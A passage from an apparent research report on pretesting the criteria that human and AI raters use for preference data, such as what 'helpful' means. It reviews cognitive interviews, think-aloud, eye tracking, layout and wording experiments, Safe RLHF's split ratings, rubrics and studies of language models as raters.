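These results are probably too pessimistic for a developer with one criterion to test. The interviews averaged 34 minutes and covered 60 questions, or about half a minute each, and most of the interviewers had little experience of the method. An hour spent on "helpful" alone should reveal much more about it. Some of the 210 problems may also have been false alarms, for example because the coders took one person's odd remark too seriously. But the 210 includes only problems that came up in at least one of the 90 interviews, so the true number could be higher.

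A developer also has less reason than a survey researcher to worry about rare interpretations. If 5% of raters hold a particular interpretation and it changes their choice in 10% of pairs, it affects one comparison in 200. A small pretest is good at finding widely shared interpretations, which affect a reward model most.

When a small group does most of the rating, the developer can interview all of them. In Anthropic's early data, about 20 people had made roughly 80% of the comparisons. If four of those 20 shared an interpretation and each interview had a 50% chance of revealing it, the chance that all four interviews would miss it is about 6%. Twenty hours of interviews would add little to the work of collecting tens of thousands of comparisons.

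Interviews don't give a reliable estimate of how common an interpretation is. If three out of ten raters share one, the proportion in the whole workforce might be anything from a tenth to more than half. For a better estimate, the developer can put the most useful probe on the screen and have several hundred raters type a reply. Lenzner and Neuert (2017), in *Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing*, describe this approach as quicker and cheaper than face-to-face interviews. It suits raters because they already work online, but nobody is there to follow up when a rater types only "it was better".

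### Finding a problem and fixing it

Presser, Couper and colleagues (2004) write in *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* that textbooks and experienced researchers call pretesting indispensable. There is less evidence that it improves the data.

*An experimental test of the effectiveness of cognitive interviewing in pretesting questionnaires* (Lenzner, Hadler and Neuert, 2022) is one of the most direct tests. It began with ten interviews about a draft question that asked people to rate their "financial knowledge" from 1 to 7. The question was for a German survey of people aged 50 and over. Some interviewees took it to mean knowledge of complicated matters such as the stock market, and rated themselves low. Others thought of managing a household budget and rated themselves higher.

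The survey's designers meant both kinds of knowledge, so Lenzner and colleagues added a definition that included both. They then gave 2,200 people in a web survey either the original or the revised question. They concluded that the interviews had identified a real problem, but that interviews don't necessarily fix a question or improve the data.

A revised definition can introduce its own slant. The new one listed budgeting, insurance, debt and other personal matters at some length, and the researchers predicted that this would draw people's attention towards household finances and away from the broader meaning. A developer could make the same mistake by defining "helpful" with four sentences about completeness and one about brevity.

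Lenzner and colleagues describe two earlier studies with similar findings. In 1997, Willis and Schechter used interviews to predict how the answers to five questions would change after rewording, and later surveys confirmed the predictions for four of them. In 2004, Forsyth and colleagues tested 12 questions with interviews and other methods. Questions that had looked very problematic in the pretest also caused problems in a telephone survey. Interviewers reported that respondents had less difficulty with the revised versions but that they themselves had more, for example in reading them aloud.

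*Evaluating Survey Questions*, by Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau, compared cognitive interviews with expert reviews and three statistical methods. The five methods often identified different questions as the worst. But the interview results agreed considerably with statistical estimates of validity, which is how well a question measures what it is meant to measure. This is encouraging for a test of "helpful", because a consistency check can't detect raters who misread the word the same way every time.

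Two pretests of the same question often produce different lists of problems. Blair and Conrad reviewed studies that compared separate samples of people, separate coders of the same interviews, and separate teams testing the same questionnaire. They found that agreement was "not especially high" in any of these comparisons. This may be because a questionnaire contains many real problems and each small pretest finds only some of them. If so, both lists may be right, and more interviews should bring them closer together.

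But interviewers and coders also make mistakes. *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews* (2009), an earlier paper by the same researchers, examines them. An interviewer who expects raters to confuse "helpful" with "detailed" will tend to hear evidence of this in what they say. And a rater who had never thought about what "helpful" means may make up a definition when asked and stick to it for the rest of the interview, although it played no part in the original choice.

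Interviewers can avoid such false alarms by probing only when a rater picks an answer in a test pair that the developer's definition rules out. For "helpful", this works better than waiting for signs of difficulty, such as hesitating or changing an answer, because someone who misreads an everyday word doesn't hesitate.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The most serious objection to cognitive interviews is that people often don't know why they chose something. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people who explain their judgments often give plausible reasons without any special insight into what influenced them. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

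A rater swayed by a numbered list may be in the same situation, which would put *d* close to zero in the detection formula. Suppose a cue sways 60% of raters, but only one in a hundred interviews with those raters reveals its influence. A pretest of thirty interviews would then have about a 17% chance of detecting it.

Raters' stated reasons can be hard to interpret, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset in which raters chose between model answers and explained their choices in writing. A language model sorted the reasons by the qualities they mentioned. About 90% mentioned something close to the dataset's own criteria, such as helpfulness or correctness, while 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned similarity to the prompt, which includes agreeing with the user. The researchers take this as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance worked. It may have, but raters may also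 have left style out because they knew they weren't supposed to reward it, or because they didn't notice its influence.

One reply to Nisbett and Wilson is that a pretest of a criterion only has to show what the rater believes the task to be, not what caused a choice. A rater who has decided that a helpful answer covers everything can usually say so, just as a person who counts cigars as cigarettes can. I find this convincing for differing interpretations of a word, which are beliefs about its meaning, but it doesn't help with cues that influence raters without their noticing.

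The interviewer can also compare the rater's stated definition with the rater's choices. Suppose a rater says that a helpful answer is short and to the point, but picks the padded answer in four sets out of five. The stated definition doesn't explain those choices. The rater may have made it up for the interviewer, or length may be affecting the choices without the rater noticing. Either way, a new definition alone may not be enough.

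Others have replied that people are better at reporting their thoughts as they work than at explaining themselves afterwards. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended thinking aloud on these grounds. Thinking aloud helps only if talking doesn't change the judgment. According to *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behavior, although some individual studies have found that it does.

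Wurgaft and colleagues had 640 people think aloud while they tried to make 24 from four given numbers. Another 60 people did the task without being asked to talk. Those who thought aloud took longer, 125 seconds on average versus 118, and solved 49% of the problems instead of 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same problems tended to be hard for both groups, so talking didn't seem to change how people approached them.

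Arithmetic is a favorable case, however, because people work through it in steps they can put into words. A rater may prefer one answer within seconds, and Blair and Conrad warn that people have little to report about a judgment they already hold, beyond "I just know that." Even in the arithmetic task, the researchers discarded 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant. If raters said as little in an interview about "helpful", the interviewer would have to rely mostly on the probes and test pairs.

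### What raters read before they choose

By watching a rater, an interviewer can learn things the rater can't or won't report. Neuert and Lenzner (2016), in *Incorporating eye tracking into cognitive interviewing to pretest survey questions*, interviewed 83 people about a 52-item questionnaire. For about half of them, an eye tracker first recorded where they looked as they filled it in, and the interviewer could then ask about anything unusual, such as a word they had read several times. Interviews with eye tracking found more problems, and more problematic questions, than interviews alone.

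Neuert and Lenzner explain that people may not notice a difficulty, or may hide it to avoid looking ignorant. Eye movements can reveal such difficulties and show whether someone read the instructions at all, but they don't reveal the cause of a problem. Someone may look at a word for a long time because it is confusing or because it is interesting, so Neuert and Lenzner consider a follow-up interview essential.

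De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, used a similar method to study people choosing the more helpful answer. Three people judged each of 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with 300 participants in all. Eye tracking wouldn't have been practical for so many people working at home, so the researchers blurred the text and participants uncovered it with the mouse as they read. Earlier research had found that this gives results close to those of eye tracking.

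Participants often chose without reading both answers to the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. They reread something in 54% of cases, most often the answer they ended up choosing. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people reread that answer to confirm their choice.

A rater can reasonably skip the rest of an answer if the first line shows that it is about the wrong subject. Pairs of participants who disagreed had also read about as much of the text as pairs who agreed. But a rater who stops halfway through a long answer knows that it is long, not whether the second half adds anything. A definition of "helpful" that warns against padding would do little good if raters don't read far enough to find it.

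An ordinary interview could easily miss this. People who know someone is watching probably read more carefully than they would alone, and people who read the answers aloud can't skim them. A developer could instead track a few raters at their normal work and interview them afterwards about specific moments. The interviewer might ask, "You stopped halfway down this answer. What had you decided by then?" Because the question is about something that happened, the rater has less room to invent a reason.

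Tracking also identified comparisons worth discussing. Participants moved back and forth between the two answers in about 18% of cases, and this was more common among those who disagreed with each other. They may have been undecided between two meanings of "helpful" or found the answers equally good.

The study asked participants for their reasons, but in a way that reveals little about how they understood "helpful". After choosing the more helpful answer, they selected a reason from a list that included "More Accurate", "More Concise" and "More Helpful". The last option only repeats the question, so choosing it doesn't explain what made the answer helpful. The researchers would have learned more by providing a text box or asking a follow-up question about what made the answer helpful.

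### Pretests of questions about AI

Researchers at Google have used cognitive interviews to test survey questions similar to those raters answer. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (Paradis, Murillo and colleagues, 2025) describes questions written for software engineers who use AI to write code. The researchers wanted to measure several things, including helpfulness, which their list of definitions explains only as "how helpful the AI feature is".

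The researchers tested their questions about the task and the AI features on nine engineers, including some who weren't native English speakers. Each engineer read a question aloud, put it into their own words, explained how they would arrive at an answer and gave one. They also read the response scale aloud and suggested improvements. A second round with eight engineers covered questions about their background and their attitudes to AI.

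The second round led to major changes, even to questions that other teams had already published and used. Some were vague or asked two things at once, and some response scales confused people. The researchers removed one question, added another, changed two significantly and rewrote several items and scales. So a developer who copies a criterion from a well-known paper should not assume that it works.

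Rounds of this size could still have missed some interpretations. With *d* at 0.5, nine interviews have about a 61% chance of revealing an interpretation that a fifth of engineers hold. The engineers also rated a tool they used themselves, so unlike many raters, they knew what the user had wanted.

No one appears to have published a cognitive pretest of a preference-collection criterion such as "Which answer is more helpful?". Developers may have run some privately. Anthropic's daily discussions of hard cases with its raters probably revealed some misunderstandings, but only in cases that someone had already found difficult.

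Cost can't fully explain the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues expect developers to object that checking the quality of ratings is too expensive, and reply that even small checks can be informative. A round of 20 interviews is small by the standards of these projects. Developers may not have thought of a button marked "more helpful" as a survey question.

### Language models as pretesters

A developer could also ask a language model to find problems with a question. Olivos and Liu (2024) tried this with GPT-4 in *ChatGPTest*. One of their examples was a student's question about how often people spend time in parks and other natural places, with the options "never", "1-2 days a week" and "3-4 days a week". GPT-4 flagged the lack of an option for people who go more often and the vagueness of the word "activities". But with a slightly different prompt, it flagged a nonexistent overlap between the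 options.

Olivos and Liu also gave GPT-4 seven questions that a survey researcher had already improved. It simplified some of them well, and they considered one of its versions better than the expert's. In another question, it replaced "4 weeks" with "past month", which is less precise. They recommend using a model before interviews with people, not in place of them. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

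A better model could easily list ten possible meanings of "helpful", but the developer would still need to know which of them the raters have in mind and how many raters hold each one. A chat model may also be biased in judging this word, because its training probably included people's choices of the more helpful answer. If those people rewarded detail, the model may equate "helpful" with "detailed" and not flag the word as a problem.

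Models may be more useful for analyzing the recordings. In the arithmetic study, two researchers took 8 hours and 15 minutes on average to code 50 recordings by hand. At that rate, the full set of 4,947 would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded the full set in under two hours for $74, although it agreed with the two researchers somewhat less than they agreed with each other. With this help, a developer could interview hundreds of raters instead of 20, and have people check the passages that the model flags as possible misreadings of the word.

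## Whether changing the instructions changes the ratings

A clearer definition of "helpful" improves a language model only if raters choose differently after reading it and the reward model then learns the difference, and neither step is certain. Anthropic had told its raters that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often chose answers with links that didn't work.

Revised instructions can reduce a bias in the ratings but do little to reduce it in the trained model. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 58% of the time, and a new definition lowers this to 54%. The Bradley–Terry gap then falls by half, from 0.32 to 0.16. But by the formula used earlier for sycophancy, with β at 10, a model that initially writes the longer answer 50% of the time will end up writing it 96% of the time under the old definition and 83% under the new one.

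### Five layouts with the same definitions

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested how the layout of a rating task affects the ratings and the models trained on them. They asked 917 people in the US to mark which of 3,000 tweets contained hate speech and which contained offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples first, and could look at the definitions again at any time. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts.

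| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

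People who judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensive language used the hate speech label a quarter more often than people who saw both questions on one screen. Tiredness may explain part of the pattern, since each person labeled up to 50 tweets and Kern and colleagues suspect that the second pass was less careful. The available options may also have affected how people understood the words, since someone who can only choose "hate speech" or nothing may apply it to a tweet that is merely rude.

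The researchers then trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout. On test labels from all five layouts together, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on tweets with and without the label) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The models didn't consistently do best on test labels from their own layout, as they should have if each layout had taught its model a distinct meaning of "hate speech". Their predictions did differ, but no two groups of raters used the same layout, so we can't tell how much the predictions would have differed without a change of layout.

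These results apply only partly to comparisons of chatbot answers. A layout that makes raters quicker to call anything hateful will raise the number of hate speech labels, but it may not change which of two answers they consider worse, because it affects their judgment of both. It is more likely to affect labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". Two findings do apply to comparisons: raters with identical definitions can apply them differently, and a change in the labels doesn't guarantee a matching change in what the model learns.

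### Scoring answers one at a time

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, changed the format of the task. They took 720 items from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data, and recruited 33 raters through a graduate computer science course. Each rater scored single answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers to the same prompt or said that neither was better.

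The preference implied by the scores matched the direct choice 60% of the time. In 28% of cases, the rater had a preference in only one format, and in the remaining 12% or so, the preference reversed. Some of this disagreement is probably ordinary inconsistency, which the comparison couldn't measure because nobody repeated a task in the same format. In the three-day retest described earlier, raters repeated only 68% of their choices even though the format hadn't changed.

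Dsouza and Kovatchev also looked for items that were hard to judge in both formats. They called an item ambiguous if its two raters' scores differed by at least three points. The overlap between the two formats' ambiguous items was 0.25, where 1 would mean the items were identical. The researchers conclude that difficulty depends more on the task than on the item. But with two raters per item, a hard item will often look easy because the two happen to agree, so the overlap would be well below 1 even if the format made no difference.

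Dsouza and Kovatchev kept the instructions generic to allow for personal interpretations and never defined "quality", so their experiment tests the effect of the task format, not of a definition. Raters may have used the word differently in the two tasks, since a polite refusal can seem good by itself but useless next to an answer that solves the problem.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) similarly compared scores on a seven-point scale with choices between answers. The instructions did name some criteria, including accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, but scores and choices still disagreed in 59.4% of 500 comparisons by people. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one of the formats, and the two formats favored opposite answers in only 14.2% of the comparisons. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

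It isn't clear how raters' priorities differed between scoring answers and comparing them. According to the paper's abstract, people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when comparing. In an example in the main text, people instead chose an answer for its density but gave it a low score for the same quality.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the rating format affects the reward model. Using labels from GPT-3.5 instead of people, they trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. People compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. The small model's answers won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on scores and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. But when people scored the answers separately, the advantage of training on choices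 disappeared. A developer who revises a rating task and then uses the revised task to evaluate the model may therefore overestimate the improvement.

### Ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately

Another way to revise the instructions is to split one judgment into two. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters first label each answer as safe or unsafe using a list of 14 kinds of harm. The raters then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, treating the two as independent.

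In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organized.

| | Refusal | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Ranks second | Ranks first |
| Harmlessness | Ranks first | Ranks second |
| Safety label | Safe | Unsafe |

A rater who could give only one overall preference would have to decide which quality matters more. In a less extreme case, such as a question about picking a lock, two raters could understand both words the same way and still choose different answers.

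Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A cost above zero means that an answer is probably unsafe. The language model then learned to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit *d*:

$$\text{maximize } \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

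In practice, training maximizes R − λC. The weight λ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit. The researchers therefore choose the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness by setting the limit, and raters no longer have to make it in each comparison.

Raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Under the crude model applied earlier to Anthropic's 63%, raters truly shared a judgment on 38% of comparisons for helpfulness and 33% for safety, compared with 23% for overall preference. Raters' agreement with the researchers fell from at least 90% to below 80% when they gave only an overall preference.

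This is good evidence that splitting the question changes the ratings. The evidence that it also changes the trained model is weaker. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of the model trained with Safe RLHF. The two models also differed in their training method, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the ratings.

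Separate rankings remove confusion about how to weigh the two criteria against each other, but raters can still interpret each criterion differently. The guidelines based helpfulness on "clarity, relevance, and quality", so a rater who thinks longer answers are better could still reward length. A bare refusal to help a heavy drinker would probably count as safe, because the 14 harms don't include leaving out a warning. But the list includes discussions of divisive topics, so a rater might mark down a calm explanation of abortion law.

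Splitting the question also created a difficulty. In early consultations, which worked much like an informal pretest, Dai and colleagues learned that raters might struggle with the "artificially decoupled" criteria, understandably, since few people would ordinarily call instructions for murder helpful. The researchers wrote two guides, one with examples of each harm and another explaining how the two rankings differ. We can't tell from the agreement figures how much the guides helped. The raters were also a select group of about 70, chosen from 200 candidates by a test that required 90% accuracy.

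Separate ratings can lose their benefit if someone later merges them. The widely used UltraFeedback dataset contains scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but a popular version reduces them to one preferred answer per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, compared 500 of these preferences with the scores of other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with 73.0% and 74.6% of them, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed with only 45.2%. If most of the pairs raise no safety issue, a safety scorer would choose almost at random, so the low agreement doesn't mean that the preferences favor dangerous answers.

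### Rewording the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized experiments on what happens when a developer rewords the criterion itself, rather than changing the layout or splitting the question. Its raters judged moves in a simple computer game instead of text. In the game, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Raters learned these rules and then compared two short paths.

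A "better" path could mean one that earned more points or one that reflected better decisions. The researchers give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. They asked three groups of nine people different questions. The first group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the second which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the third which path reflected "better decision-making".

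The question about outcomes shifted choices slightly towards the higher-scoring path. The question about decisions had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because people in these games tend to judge decisions anyway. In a second version of the game, with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the question about decisions again had no significant effect in the intended direction. A new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the vehicle could be expected to end up, but it significantly shifted their choices towards judging decisions.

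Training had a stronger effect. The researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them practice with feedback, and then had them rate paths. With ten people per group, training moved choices significantly towards the meaning each group had learned. When people moved on to a different game, only the training on outcomes still had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that doing the calculation for decisions and then having to learn new rules had tired people.

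The effects on the learned rewards didn't always match the effects on the ratings. People trained to judge outcomes did so more consistently than untrained people, but the rewards learned from their choices led to good play less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical problem with inferring rewards from this kind of choice. In the new game, training on decisions had no significant effect on people's choices, yet the rewards learned from those choices led to good play more often. A developer who checks only the ratings could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect on the reward model.

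These groups were very small, and the raters knew exactly how many points everything was worth. Nobody can give a rater a similar table of values for chatbot answers. Still, the results suggest that a new phrase may have no effect or the wrong one, so a developer should test the revised question too.

### Guidelines, tools and practice

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested more detailed help for raters comparing real chatbot answers. The same raters worked on three similar sets of comparisons. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also saw notes written by a language model, which described the type of task, the qualities the user probably wanted and how to judge that particular pair. For the third, they followed a full protocol that required them to check facts with a search engine and let them consult language models.

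| What raters had | Reward model's average benchmark score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes on each pair as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol with tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The notes therefore added 0.7 points. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, which is almost as much. The full protocol added another 2.1 points, which is harder to explain by differences between the sets. I think this suggests that many of the raters' errors came from not knowing whether an answer was correct, and that being able to check helped them more than being told what to look for. But the protocol also contained detailed rules for different kinds of task, so the tools may not account for the whole gain.

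Some developers test raters' understanding before the actual rating begins. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters first judged 20 practice pairs. They had to match the researchers' choice on at least 80% of the pairs and then discuss their work with the lead rater.

A test like this is good at catching people who guess, since they have only a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. It is much worse at catching a misreading. A rater who took "better" to mean "more detailed", and so chose wrongly in one pair in ten, would pass about 96% of the time if they made no other mistakes. The discussion afterwards is more likely to reveal the problem, especially because these raters also wrote a short reason for each choice.

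Written rubrics leave less room for interpretation because they list what a good answer to a particular question must contain. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), people with legal training wrote rubrics, and the researchers used these to score answers automatically. A person then checked each resulting preference against the rubric, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which that person agreed. This filtering should produce cleaner data, but it removes the pairs that would show where people read a rubric differently.

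The most direct way to test whether the definition of "helpful" changes ratings would be to randomly assign raters to an old or a new definition, have them judge the same pairs of answers, and train a reward model on each group's choices. No one appears to have published such a test. Anthropic later told raters to prefer explanations over evasion, but the raters and models changed at the same time, so the effect of the new instruction can't be isolated.

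### Do AI raters avoid the problem?

A language model can read the full definition before every judgment and never gets tired. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes its labels more dependable. They gave seven models the 3,000 tweets from the layout experiment, with the same definitions each time. They varied whether the models judged hate speech and offensive language together or separately, whether they were given one tweet or six at a time, and whether they had to state their confidence.

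On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a typical model's agreement with itself was 0.91 when it repeated the same task and 0.76 when the design changed. Its agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.54.

Different models also applied the same definition differently. GPT-4o-mini labeled 39.8% of the tweets as hate speech on average, while GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6%. A developer who replaces human raters with a model still has to find out how that model interprets the criterion. Repeating the task won't reveal this, because a model, like a person, can misread a word the same way every time.

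Pretests with people won't reveal how wording affects a model's labels. Asking both questions together made people label about six percentage points fewer tweets as offensive, but made the models label almost three points more. Reiter and colleagues conclude that human pretests can find risks in a concept or its wording, but that developers have to test the model itself. A model's stated confidence isn't a good substitute, because it matched the model's agreement with itself much better than its agreement with people. The study didn't include Claude or Gemini, and some of its models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current raters.

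Razeghi points out that an AI rater given written principles, much like a human rater, still has to interpret the user's request, decide which principles apply and choose between them when they conflict.

Written criteria can also build in the preferences a developer wants to avoid. When Dai and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate their models, they gave it nine factors to consider for helpfulness, including completeness, depth of explanation and engaging the user, but not brevity. They then told GPT-4 to avoid any bias towards length. A model that followed all of these instructions could still choose the longer answer most of the time.

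Their harmlessness prompt has a similar problem. They asked GPT-4 to consider whether an answer "skillfully avoids or neutrally handles" political controversy, so evasion could earn a good score. They also told it to score answers higher if they followed the user's instructions, which brings helpfulness into a judgment that was supposed to exclude it. An expert review of the prompt could have caught this without any interviews.

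Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models used as raters agreed with each other more than human raters did, and they think this agreement may reflect a shared bias. The models' choices were moderately correlated with people's, but the models and people often disagreed about how much better the preferred answer was.

Examples may convey a criterion to a model better than a definition alone. When Liu and colleagues had language models filter preference data without human guidance, the reward model's score rose by 0.1 points. Showing the models similar comparisons that people had already judged added 0.9 points. But a model can also learn the raters' misreadings from such examples, so the developer still needs to know how those raters understood the criterion.
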